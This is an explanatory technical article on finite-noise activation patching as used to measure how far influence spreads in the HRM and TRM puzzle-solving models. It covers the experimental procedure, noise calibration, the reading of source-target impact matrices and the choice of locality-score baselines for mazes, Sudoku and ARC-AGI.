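# Finite-noise activation patching: what it measures about information flow in neural networks, and when it misleads

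## What is activation patching, and why use noise?

Activation patching is a method for finding out how the parts of a neural network affect one another. An experimenter runs the network on an input, changes one of its internal states partway through, lets the computation finish, and compares the result with an undisturbed run. In finite-noise activation patching, the change is random noise of a chosen size at one position, and the experimenter measures how much the network's states change at every other position. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, used the method on small puzzle-solving networks to measure how far influence travels between the cells of a maze or Sudoku grid.

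### One vector per position

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. The list at a given point in the computation is called an activation vector. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps one activation vector for each position in its input. The positions in a sentence are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while those in a Sudoku are the 81 cells. The puzzle solver HRM, described below, uses 512 numbers per vector, so a snapshot of one of its states during a Sudoku is a table with 81 rows and 512 columns.

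The vectors change from layer to layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, the step that gathers information from other positions. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on position $i$ alone. In this design a disturbance at one position can reach another only through attention. GPT-style language models add a restriction, since each token draws only on the tokens before it. HRM's transformers are of the encoder type and have no such restriction, so a single layer could in principle carry a disturbance from any cell to any other. If an experiment finds that effects stay close to their source, the wiring did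 not force that result.

The experiment runs the network twice. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in a puzzle and records the activation vectors. The patched run uses the same puzzle and weights, but the experimenter changes one vector at one moment and lets everything after it proceed normally. The two runs are identical up to that moment, so any later difference comes from the change. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) points out that an experimenter can rerun a network on the same input under any intervention. Medicine has no equivalent, because a patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B instead.

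### What an intervention adds to a correlation

An older way to study a network's interior is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact about the input from an activation vector. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) used probes on HRM's states to predict whether a Sudoku grid broke a rule, or whether a maze path connected start to goal, with about 90% accuracy at the final step. This accuracy alone doesn't show that HRM keeps track of broken rules and uses that knowledge to repair its answer.

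The probes alone cannot support this causal claim. They show that the vectors look different when a rule is broken, but this is a correlation, and the later stages of the network may ignore the difference. So Rodrigues and Kang intervened by removing from the states the directions the probes relied on and letting the network continue. Its performance fell about as much as when they removed random directions. The probes could read the information, but Rodrigues and Kang found no sign that HRM depended on those directions in particular. HRM may still use the information, because it may also lie along other directions that the removal left intact. Even so, the intervention tested the causal claim, which the 90% accuracy could not do.

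### From borrowed activations to noise

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models. They illustrate it with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease, and the analyst wants to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a single neuron or attention head plays the aspirin's role. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change went through a particular neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken under "man".

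This needs a second prompt to borrow from, but Meng and colleagues used noise instead. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle", and compared three runs. The first run used the clean prompt. In the second, they added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the subject, which are the vectors that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. In the third, they kept the noisy subject but restored one internal vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. If this made "Seattle" likely again, that vector mattered for the prediction.

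Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and restoring the single most effective vector at the subject's last token raised it to 19.5%. Meng and colleagues named the procedure causal tracing. When they used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the damage was so slight that they could hardly see the effect of any restoration. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure, also with noise of three standard deviations.

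Although causal tracing adds noise, it is a restoring experiment. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which puts a clean activation into a damaged run to see what behaviour returns, from noising, which damages an activation in a clean run to see what behaviour is lost. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs that state. The two tests can give different results. Suppose component C works only if A and B are both intact. Damaging A alone then breaks C, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it, because B is still damaged. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone repairs C, but damaging A alone has no effect on it.

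Finite-noise patching is a noising experiment. Miyanishi and Morimura add noise to one activation vector inside the network, at one position, and restore nothing. They then look at the activation vectors at all positions, whereas Meng and colleagues looked at the probability of one word. Like other noising experiments, the method can miss information the network uses if the network can get the same answer another way. For example, if a network can work out a Sudoku cell from either its row or its 3×3 box, noise in the row may barely change the answer, even though the network normally uses the row.

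An experimenter can apply noise in the same way at every cell of a maze, without choosing a replacement vector. Language supplies pairs to swap, such as "nurse" and "man", but a cell in the middle of a maze has no obvious counterpart, and a vector from another maze carries information about that maze. Another option is to compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the network responds to infinitely small changes. Miyanishi and Morimura use Jacobians as a secondary check and base their causal claims on finite noise, which they regard as closer to what happens when a state changes by an appreciable amount. However, a noisy vector may resemble nothing the network produces in normal operation, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that noise and token replacement can identify different components as important.

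### HRM, TRM and their puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. It has 27 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, and it learns each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. It writes out no reasoning in words. Instead it revises two internal states over and over: a low-level or L state, $z_L$, and a high-level or H state, $z_H$. Each holds one vector per cell. With $\tilde{x}$ for the embedded puzzle and $t$ for the time step, the updates are

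$$z_L(t) = f_L\big(\tilde{x},\, z_H(t-1),\, z_L(t-1)\big)$$

$$z_H(t) = f_H\big(z_L(t),\, z_H(t-1)\big) \ \text{ when } T \text{ divides } t, \qquad z_H(t) = z_H(t-1) \ \text{ at all other steps}$$

The modules $f_L$ and $f_H$ are separate transformers with the same design. The L state changes at every step, and the H state changes only at every $T$-th step. Wang and colleagues set $T = 2$ and ran two such cycles, so one forward pass contains four L updates and two H updates. The model then decodes an answer from $z_H$. An outer loop repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the final states of the previous pass. The puzzle enters the L update directly and reaches the H state only through L.

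The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, derived from HRM, keeps the two states but has only one module, a network of two layers. The same weights perform both updates:

$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_L + z_H)$$

An L update differs from an H update only in that its sum includes the puzzle $x$. Because the weights are the same, any difference between H and L in TRM must come from the inputs and the history of the states. TRM is smaller than HRM but solved 87.4% of the Sudoku test puzzles against HRM's 55.0%, and 85.3% of the mazes against 74.5%. The best Sudoku version replaces attention with an MLP that mixes information across cells, a second route by which a disturbance can travel.

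Both models work on three kinds of puzzle. In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, and that path is always longer than 110. Sudoku Extreme consists of 9×9 Sudokus so hard that a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. In ARC-AGI, the solver gets two or three pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. All three puzzles have their own geometry, so "near" and "far" don't depend on what the network learned. Miyanishi and Morimura also tried their method on MTU3D, a much larger model that locates objects in 3D scans of rooms. Its positions are objects rather than cells.

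### Does the H state plan and the L state execute?

Wang and colleagues, who took inspiration from the brain, describe the H module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and the L module for "rapid, detailed computations". Part of their evidence is the number of independent directions in which each state varies. In the trained HRM, this was about 90 for the H state and 30 for the L state, while in an untrained copy it was near 41 for both, so the difference evidently came from training. But greater variety in the H state doesn't show that the H module plans, and Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

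Other work has cast doubt on how much the hierarchy contributes. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in HRM's pipeline without any tuning, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score. Most of the gain came from the outer loop. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. On Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM. Ren and Liu, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), cite earlier results of this kind as their reason for leaving the H/L split out of their analysis.

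The split can help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced TRM to a single state, its Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, although keeping two states but giving each its own network also lowered accuracy, to 82.4%. These comparisons don't show what the H state does in a trained HRM, because a network without an H state may do equally well by other means.

Miyanishi and Morimura therefore treat the planning story as "a hypothesis, not a mechanistic measurement", and ask how far the effects of noise spread. If the H state plans globally and the L state works locally, noise in the H state at one maze cell should disturb cells far away along the route, while the effects of noise in the L state should fade within a few cells. Jolicoeur-Martineau instead reads the H state, $z_H$, as the current draft of the answer and the L state, $z_L$, as the working notes behind it. On that reading, if each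 cell's H vector mainly holds that cell's part of the draft, noise there should do most of its damage at or near that cell.

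## How is a finite-noise patching experiment run?

In the usual patching experiment on a language model, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, the experimenter patches one layer or attention head at a time and looks at how the output changes. In finite-noise patching, the experimenter patches one position at a time instead, and can look at the internal states as well as the output.

### The procedure

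Miyanishi and Morimura write $a$ for the state that receives the noise and $b$ for the state they read afterwards. A pair of these states, such as H to H, is called a channel. The source site is $v$ and a target site is $u$. For one of the 512-number states of HRM or TRM, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Choose a channel $a \to b$ and a moment in the recursion: the update before which the noise goes in, and the update after which you will read the result.
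2. Run the network on a puzzle without touching it. Save the state $z_a$ at the first of those points, the state $z_b$ at the second, and the decoded answer.
3. Choose a source site $v$. Draw a vector $\epsilon$ of 512 independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replace $z_a[v]$ with $z_a[v] + \sigma_a \epsilon$. Leave the vectors at all other sites alone.
4. Let the network run on from there, with the same puzzle and the same number of passes as in the clean run.
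5. At every target site $u$, including $v$ itself, compute how far the captured vector has moved:

$$A_{a \to b}[u,v] = \big\| z_b^{\text{patched}}[u] - z_b^{\text{clean}}[u] \big\|_2$$

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with $k$ fresh draws of $\epsilon$ and average the $k$ values of $A[u,v]$.
7. Move to the next source site. Once every valid site has had its turn, the averages make up the impact matrix for this puzzle.
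8. Repeat with more puzzles.

The double bars in step 5 stand for ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a vector had only two numbers and noise moved it from (3, 4) to (3, 1), $A$ would be 3. In step 6, the lengths are taken before averaging because two draws may push a target in opposite directions, and averaging the difference vectors first would make the two effects cancel.

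The valid sites depend on the puzzle. In Sudoku, all 81 cells are valid. For mazes, Miyanishi and Morimura measure distance along the solution path, and for ARC-AGI they use the coloured foreground cells. The network may also have positions that don't correspond to any cell. For example, Wang and colleagues put a learned vector in front of each ARC-AGI puzzle to identify it. A program has to skip that position when it matches vectors to cells, although noise can still travel through it.

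The clean and patched runs must be comparable when they are read. HRM has a learned rule for stopping early, and noise could trigger it sooner in one run than in the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM uses early stopping only during training and runs all 16 passes at test time, so fixing the number of passes doesn't change how the model is normally tested. The starting states don't add randomness, since Wang and colleagues drew them once and kept them fixed. A simple test of the program is to set $\sigma_a = 0$, which should make every entry of $A$ zero.

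### Where exactly does the noise go in?

In step 1, the experimenter has to add the noise before an update. If the experimenter adds noise to the H state after that state's update and reads the same state, only the source site will have changed, because no update has yet carried the noise to other sites.

Two different experiments could reasonably be called patching "H to H", because the old H state feeds both the last L update of a cycle and the H update that follows. An experimenter can put the noisy version of that state into the H update alone, which sends the noise through the H module once. If the noisy version goes into both updates, the noise also reaches the new H state through L and can spread further along the way.

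Miyanishi and Morimura report results for a within-H channel and a cross-cycle channel, cross-HH, in which the H state carries the noise from one cycle into the next. Judging by their names, within-H is probably the short route through a single H update, and cross-HH probably also includes all the L updates of the following cycle (two in HRM, and four or six in TRM). But they don't state the injection point for either channel, so someone repeating the work would have to try the alternatives.

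### Two ways to measure an effect

The activation change $A$ is one of two measurements that Miyanishi and Morimura use. In HRM it has a natural scale. Each module ends with RMSNorm, a normalisation step that rescales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. Wang and colleagues left out the learned scale factor that often follows this step, so every updated vector of 512 numbers has a length of $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6. Two unrelated vectors of that length differ by about 32, and no two can differ by more than about 45. An $A$ of 2 is therefore a small change, and an $A$ of 30 means that the state at that cell has little in common with its clean version.

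The other measurement is loss of accuracy. Here the experimenter lets the network decode an answer in both runs and checks each cell against the correct solution. A cell in a single run is either right or wrong, so a loss of accuracy is an average over noise draws and puzzles. The loss at the source site itself is the self-drop:

$$\text{self-drop}(v) = \text{accuracy at } v \text{ in clean runs} \;-\; \text{accuracy at } v \text{ with noise at } v$$

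If the network gets a cell right in 95% of clean runs and in 65% of runs with noise at that cell, the self-drop is 0.30. Miyanishi and Morimura give no formula, and they label one set of plots "self-drop fractions", which might mean the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, or 0.32 in this example. The two definitions give similar values when the clean accuracy is high, but they differ more at cells the network often gets wrong, where noise has little accuracy to remove.

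The headline results, which are based on activation change, are heatmaps of sources against targets and a table comparing locality scores (the share of the change that falls near the source) across six combinations of model and puzzle. The reliability check, which tests whether the noise had any effect at its own site, uses accuracy. The curves that show the effect fading with distance for mazes and Sudoku also appear to use accuracy, since their unnormalised versions are accuracy drops.

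This distinction matters because the measurements can disagree. A cell's vector may move a long way in directions that don't affect the decoded digit, while a small movement may flip the digit if two candidates were nearly tied. Passing the accuracy check shows that a channel's noise can damage answers, but the channel's locality score counts all vector movement, harmful or not.

The gap is wider for the L state, since noise there can lower accuracy only after it has passed into H. For the channel from L to L, $A$ describes what happened inside the L state, while the self-drop also depends on how the noise passes into H and affects the answer. It is also unclear how Miyanishi and Morimura obtained a separate self-drop for each channel, because the answer comes out of the H state whichever state they capture. Presumably the channels differ in where or when noise is added.

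They also don't say when they decode the answer for this check. The answer at the source cell may be wrong at the end of the disturbed pass, and later passes may correct it. This is plausible because the model is trained to improve whatever states it receives. The same noise could therefore give quite different self-drops depending on whether accuracy is measured after one pass or after 16.

### Choosing the size of the noise

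$\sigma_a$ sets the strength of the disturbance, and it has no obviously correct value. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the success of noise-based patching in language models depends heavily on it. Miyanishi and Morimura set $\sigma_a$ by one of two rules, depending on the puzzle. They chose it without using the locality score, so they did not pick the noise that made the effects look most local.

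For mazes and Sudoku, the noise was chosen to produce a self-drop of roughly 30% at one probe position. To implement this, one would pick a cell, run the experiment there at a series of noise sizes, and keep the size that lowers the cell's accuracy by about 0.30. The same size is then used for every source site.

Matching the self-drop equalises harm across models that may differ greatly in their sensitivity to a given $\sigma$, but only at the probe position. If the probe is a maze cell at a junction, where the network has to choose between two corridors, noise that causes a 30% drop there may cause none in the middle of a long corridor. If the probe is in the corridor, reaching the same drop will take stronger noise, which may make performance at the junctions collapse. Miyanishi and Morimura don't say how they chose the position.

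Other channels may also miss the target self-drop. The subscript in $\sigma_a$ implies that the H state and the L state can each have their own noise size, but not that each size was calibrated separately. Even if it was, a size that gives a 30% self-drop when the noise enters just before an H update may not do so when the noise enters a cycle earlier. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore plot the self-drop of every channel against the 0.3 target.

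The target self-drop can only be measured roughly. If the calibration used 50 puzzles with one noise draw each, on a cell that the clean network always gets right, a measured self-drop of 30% would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. With 30 puzzles, the margin would be about 16 points. More draws per puzzle would narrow it somewhat.

For ARC-AGI, Miyanishi and Morimura instead use a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1. They don't define the ratio. The most natural reading is that the noise has the same average squared size as the state it disturbs. In HRM, the average squared entry of an updated state is 1, so this reading gives $\sigma = 1$. The noise vector is then about 22.6 long, the same as the state, and their sum points about 45 degrees away from the clean vector. In 512 dimensions the length of a random draw varies by only about 3%, so separate draws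 differ almost entirely in direction. On another possible reading, "signal" means only the variation of a state around its average, which would make the noise weaker.

An SNR of 1 fixes the size of the noise relative to the state, but not the harm it does. Noise as large as the state may do little harm in one state, because the next module is insensitive to most of the noise's directions, yet destroy the answer entirely in another. Noise in the H state and noise in the L state can therefore have the same SNR and very different self-drops. The maze and Sudoku rule has the opposite weakness, since it matches the harm at a cell but lets the size of the noise differ from one model to another.

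Comparing H with L on the same puzzle type is safer than comparing ARC-AGI with mazes, because the noise follows different rules in the two puzzle types. The raw lengths in $A$ are the least comparable numbers, since they tend to grow with $\sigma$.

### Which step, and how many puzzles?

The recursive models have many steps at which noise can be added. Miyanishi and Morimura label these steps by cycle and L update, counting from zero, so H1L1 is the second L update of the second cycle. They chose H1L1 for HRM on all three kinds of puzzle. For TRM they chose H2L3 on mazes and ARC-AGI, where each of the three cycles has four L updates, and H2L5 on Sudoku, where each has six. In every case this is the last L update of a pass, followed by only one H update before the model can decode an answer.

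They chose these moments by tracking how much the states change as the model reasons. On mazes, the change drops sharply after the first pass of the outer loop. On Sudoku, the states settle over several passes, and on ARC-AGI the change doesn't drop at any single point. They also studied this early window because the answers decoded after the first pass already contain much of the final solution. The case for studying it is weaker for Sudoku and ARC-AGI, where much of the revision comes later.

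The effect of noise also depends on when in the pass it is added. In a Sudoku that Miyanishi and Morimura show for TRM, the L state decodes to a 5 in all 81 cells at the end of the first cycle, and to a varied grid by H2L5. Noise added at the end of the first cycle would disturb the network before it has much of an answer.

Adding the noise late also limits what the experiment can detect. If the noise enters just before the last L update and the reading comes at the end of the pass, the disturbance has passed through at most two modules. An influence that the network builds up over many updates, one stretch of corridor at a time, would look local in a reading taken so soon after the noise. The cross-cycle channel partly addresses this by following the noise through one more cycle.

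Miyanishi and Morimura write in their methods section that finite-noise patching uses 50 examples for each combination of model and puzzle. However, their results table lists 50 for mazes but 30 each for Sudoku and ARC-AGI, which account for four of the six combinations. The table's figures are safer to quote because they appear beside the results.

Miyanishi and Morimura also restricted the ARC-AGI puzzles to those with 2 to 15 connected objects. They ran HRM on the second version of the benchmark and TRM on the first, so a difference between the two models on ARC-AGI could come from the puzzles.

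The experiment on the 3D model MTU3D, which covers 30 scanned rooms, follows the recipe less closely. In the two scenes they illustrate, Miyanishi and Morimura set the source object's vector to zero instead of adding noise, then measure the change at the other objects as a length, as in step 5. Setting a vector to zero gives the same result every time, so there is no $\sigma$ to calibrate and no need for repeated draws.

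### What it costs

One patched run gives the effect of a source on every target at once. A Sudoku has $81 \times 81 = 6{,}561$ pairs of source and target, but an experimenter needs only 81 patched runs per noise draw to fill the whole matrix. With $k$ draws and one clean run, the number of runs for one puzzle and one noised state is

$$1 + 81k$$

which is 82 runs for a single draw and 811 for ten. The program can save both the H state and the L state during a run, so reading a second state costs nothing extra. Adding noise to a second state does, and brings the total to $1 + 162k$. Thirty Sudokus with ten draws, and with noise in H and L in turn, come to 48,630 runs. A channel with a different injection point, as cross-HH probably has, adds another $81k$ per puzzle.

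For mazes, the number of runs depends on which cells serve as sources. Adding noise to each cell of the solution path takes more than $110k$ runs per maze, and adding it to each of the 900 cells of the grid takes $900k$.

Each run takes little compute. One pass of HRM calls its modules six times. In the Sudoku setting, one pass of TRM calls its single, smaller network 21 times, in three cycles of six L updates and one H update. The patched run matches the clean run until the noise is added, so the program can start from the clean run's saved states. If the noise is added just before the last L update, only two calls remain in the pass. Following the effect through all 16 passes takes more compute, roughly 96 calls per run for HRM and 336 for TRM.

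Miyanishi and Morimura used the released versions of both models, so they didn't have to train anything. They recommend a single graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory for the lighter analyses, and they process one puzzle at a time when memory is tight. The patched runs are independent, so a larger card could handle many source cells at once.

### What a replication would have to guess

The most important missing detail is $k$, the number of noise draws. With a single draw, each entry of a puzzle's matrix reflects one random direction in a 512-dimensional space, and another draw might have picked a direction the network is more sensitive to. Averaging over puzzles and source cells reduces this randomness in a summary score, but much less in a map of individual pairs. Miyanishi and Morimura report 95% confidence intervals for their locality scores. Without $k$, a reader can't tell how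 much of the intervals' width comes from differences between puzzles and how much from the random choice of noise.

They also don't specify whether they used the attention or MLP version of TRM for Sudoku, and noise could spread differently in the two.

Reading the code would settle most of these points. Miyanishi and Morimura link to an anonymised repository, but the link did not open in early December 2026, and a search found no other public copy. A replication would therefore have to vary the injection point, the probe position and the number of draws, and check whether the locality scores stay similar.

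## How is a source-target impact matrix read?

Researchers usually draw an impact matrix as a heatmap, with brighter squares for larger effects, and then reduce it to a few scores. To read either, you have to know which axis holds the sources.

### Which axis holds the sources?

Miyanishi and Morimura write an entry as $A[u,v]$, where $u$ is the target and $v$ is the source. The first index normally picks the row, so this notation implies that rows are targets and columns are sources. In their heatmaps, however, the rows are sources and the columns are targets.

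A reader who confuses the two will mistake sources for targets. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, built an earlier impact matrix for BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They masked a target word, then masked a second word, and measured how far BERT's vector at the target moved. Their heatmap has sources in columns. For a sentence ending in "this will be a little different", the heatmap has a vertical stripe at "different", because masking that word strongly affected the vectors at the words before it. In Miyanishi and Morimura's heatmaps, the same influence would appear as a horizontal stripe, and a vertical stripe would mean that many sources affected one target.

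The heatmap sometimes shows whether sources are in rows or columns. In a GPT-style model, tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the heatmap is blank below the diagonal when sources are in rows. HRM's heatmap has no blank half, and its diagonal doesn't reveal the orientation because it stays the same when rows and columns are swapped. The surest check is to add noise at a single site and see whether a row or a column fills in.

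### What the patterns suggest

With sources in rows, the common patterns have these readings:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bright diagonal | Noise mostly stays at its source | The network adds each site's old vector to its new one, so some noise stays there in any case |
| Bright band beside the diagonal | Noise reaches the next sites in the list | The order of the list may not match distance in the puzzle |
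| Bright row | Noise at one source changes many targets | The network is unusually sensitive to noise at that site |
| Bright column | Many sources change the same target | The target is unstable and moves after almost any disturbance |
| Uniform background | Every source affects every target about equally | The noise upsets the whole computation, whatever its source |

A band on only one side of the diagonal suggests that influence runs in one direction. For example, if the list follows a maze path from start to goal, each square just right of the diagonal holds the effect of a cell on the next cell towards the goal. A band on that side alone would mean that influence runs forwards along the path but not backwards.

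The order of the list matters a great deal for grids. Wang and colleagues flatten each grid into a sequence before HRM processes it. In a Sudoku read line by line, each cell comes nine places after the one directly above it, so a cell's effect on the one directly below it appears in a stripe nine squares from the diagonal. The first 3×3 box consists of cells 1–3, 10–12 and 19–21, so an effect confined to that box appears as three short bright runs separated by gaps, which could be mistaken for long-range influence. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) describes the same thing in models that generate video, where attention within a frame produces blocks in the heatmap and attention to the same spot in successive frames produces evenly spaced diagonal stripes.

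A stripe can also reflect a site's position more than its content. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) maps how strongly each token in a small Llama model attends to each other token, with the attended tokens in columns. The diagonal has values of about 1.5, but the column for the first token reaches about 6.1. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink, and it occurs at the first token whatever the text. These are attention scores, not effects of an intervention, but it is also worth checking whether a bright row in an impact matrix stays at the same site when the puzzle changes.

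### Where a source writes and where a target receives

Take three sites, with sources in rows and targets in columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing a row by its total gives the share of that source's effect that falls on each target. Dividing a column by its total gives the share of the effect on that target that comes from each source. For example, site 2's row is 0, 1, 0, so all of its effect is on itself. But its column is 1, 1, 1, so only a third of the effect on it comes from itself, and the rest comes from sites 1 and 3.

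| Site | Share of outgoing effect that stays at the site | Share of incoming effect that comes from the site itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% |
| 2 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 3 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Average | 82% | 71% |

The diagonal also holds 9 of the 12 units in the whole matrix, or 75%. All three percentages are correct measures of how much of the effect is local, but they use different denominators, so a score means little unless you know its denominator.

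Dividing by a row's total removes any factor that the whole row shares, as *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) proves for attention matrices. Suppose noise at site 2 had a hundred times the effect, so that its row became 0, 100, 0. Its outgoing share would still be 100%, but its incoming share would rise from 33% to 98%. Differences in how sensitive the network is to noise at each source therefore distort only incoming shares, while unstable targets distort only outgoing shares.

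Comparing rows with columns can mislead if the entries have been divided by only row totals or only column totals. In the original matrix, site 3 sends 1 unit to site 2 and receives 1 unit from site 1, so the two amounts are equal. After division by row totals, it sends 1/5 and receives 1/6, so it looks like a net sender. Caloia, Cipollini and Muzzioli (2019), in *How do normalization schemes affect net spillovers?*, found this problem in a well-known study of how volatility spreads between financial markets. When they divided by row or column totals, the bond market seemed to receive less volatility from other markets than the commodity market did, but the order reversed when they divided the whole table by a single number, which keeps all entries comparable.

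Miyanishi and Morimura use both directions in one paper. Their locality score for noise sums over targets, so it describes outgoing effects. Their Jacobian score sums over sources. With $K[u,v]$ for the size of the derivative of target $u$ with respect to source $v$, and $P$ for the number of sites, it is

$$\ell(K) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_u \frac{K[u,u]}{\sum_v K[u,v]}$$

This is the average in the last column of the table above, applied to derivatives. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) also normalises derivatives over sources, to find how large a neighbourhood each site draws on. The Jacobian score counts only the site itself as local, whereas the locality score for noise counts a whole neighbourhood. If the two scores differ for a model, the reason may be the direction or the neighbourhood size rather than a difference between noise and derivatives.

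### The locality score and its baselines

For a source $v$ with neighbourhood $N(v)$, the locality score is

$$\ell(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A[u,v]}{\sum_u A[u,v]}$$

or the activation change inside the neighbourhood divided by the change at all valid sites. Averaging over sources gives one number for the matrix. The neighbourhood depends on the puzzle:

- In a maze, it is the source and the cells one step away along the solution path.
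- In a Sudoku, it is the 3×3 box that contains the source.
- In ARC-AGI, it is the connected object that contains the source.

These choices affect what counts as local. Two maze cells on either side of a wall touch in the grid but may be 40 steps apart along the path, so an effect that crosses the wall counts as distant when distance is measured along the path. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that a Maze-Hard puzzle can have several optimal paths while the training target contains only one of them. A network that is partly following another path could spread its effects locally along that path and still get a low score. Mazes with a single solution would avoid this problem.

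In Sudoku, the box covers only one of the game's three rules. A cell constrains 20 others: 8 in its box, 6 more in its row and 6 more in its column. If noise changed the source and those 20 cells equally, and nothing else, the score would be 9/21, or .43. More than half of the change would count as non-local, even though the rules link every changed cell to the source.

The score needs a baseline because some of the change falls inside the neighbourhood even when the effect has no spatial pattern. If noise changed every valid site equally, the score would equal the neighbourhood's share of the sites. For a Sudoku box, this is 9/81, or .111. A maze neighbourhood normally has three cells, and the paths are longer than 110 cells, so the baseline is below .03. Miyanishi and Morimura's figure of .026 corresponds to a path of about 114 cells.

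ARC-AGI has no single baseline, because objects differ in size. If a grid has $n$ coloured cells in objects of sizes $s_1, s_2, \dots$, a source in object $k$ has a baseline of $s_k/n$, and the average over all sources is

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{s_k}{n}\right)^2$$

Two equal objects give a score of .50, and ten equal objects give .10. One object of 30 cells plus ten single cells gives .57, because most sources lie in the large object. A grid with only one object would always score 1, which may be why Miyanishi and Morimura required at least two.

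They also ran a separate Sudoku analysis that leaves out the diagonal and sorts the remaining pairs by the rule that links the two cells. Each source has 80 possible targets, which gives these baselines:

| Relation to the source | Targets per source | Pairs in the whole matrix | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same box | 8 | 648 | .100 |
| Same row, different box | 6 | 486 | .075 |
| Same column, different box | 6 | 486 | .075 |
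| Other | 60 | 4,860 | .750 |

The box has a baseline of .111 in the locality score and .100 here only because the locality score includes the source cell. The difference in baselines is small, but including the source can change the score itself a great deal. Suppose noise moves the source's vector by 10 and each of the other 80 vectors by 0.5. Away from the source the effect is perfectly even, and the box gets exactly .100 of it. The locality score is nevertheless

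$$\frac{10 + 8 \times 0.5}{10 + 80 \times 0.5} = \frac{14}{50} = .28$$

which is two and a half times its baseline. A high locality score can therefore mean that noise stays where the experimenter put it, without any preference for neighbours over distant cells. To tell these apart, an analyst has to report the source's own share separately or leave out the diagonal.

In the same example, the score depends heavily on whether it adds lengths or squared lengths. With plain lengths, the 80 small changes sum to 40 and outweigh the one large change of 10 at the source. With squared lengths, the small changes would sum to only 20, against 100 for the source, and the score would be .85. Neither version is wrong, but plain lengths give much more weight to small changes spread across many cells.

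### Why scores from different puzzles don't compare

Suppose a channel scores .20 on mazes and .40 on Sudoku. The Sudoku score is higher, but the maze score is 7.7 times its baseline and the Sudoku score only 3.6 times. Dividing by the baseline doesn't make them comparable, though, because the largest possible ratio is 9 for Sudoku and about 38 for mazes. You could instead ask how far each score has moved from its baseline towards 1:

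$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

This gives .18 for mazes and .33 for Sudoku, so Sudoku again scores higher. No calculation can determine which task should rank higher, because one step along a path and a 3×3 box are different definitions of "near". Comparing the H and L states on the same set of puzzles avoids the problem.

The experiment on rooms uses another definition. For MTU3D, Miyanishi and Morimura set a distance that puts about seven objects near each source, and they calculate the baseline from pairs of different objects. In a room with 27 objects, seven of the 26 other objects would be near the source, giving a baseline of 7/26, or .27. A score of .27 would therefore be no better than chance in that room, although it would be ten times the baseline in a maze.

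### How effects fade with distance

A locality score has a sharp cutoff, so in a maze, an effect two steps away counts the same as one a hundred steps away. A distance-decay curve distinguishes them by plotting the size of the effect against distance. Miyanishi and Morimura hold the target fixed for these curves and move the source away from it, so the curves show how sources at different distances affect a given target.

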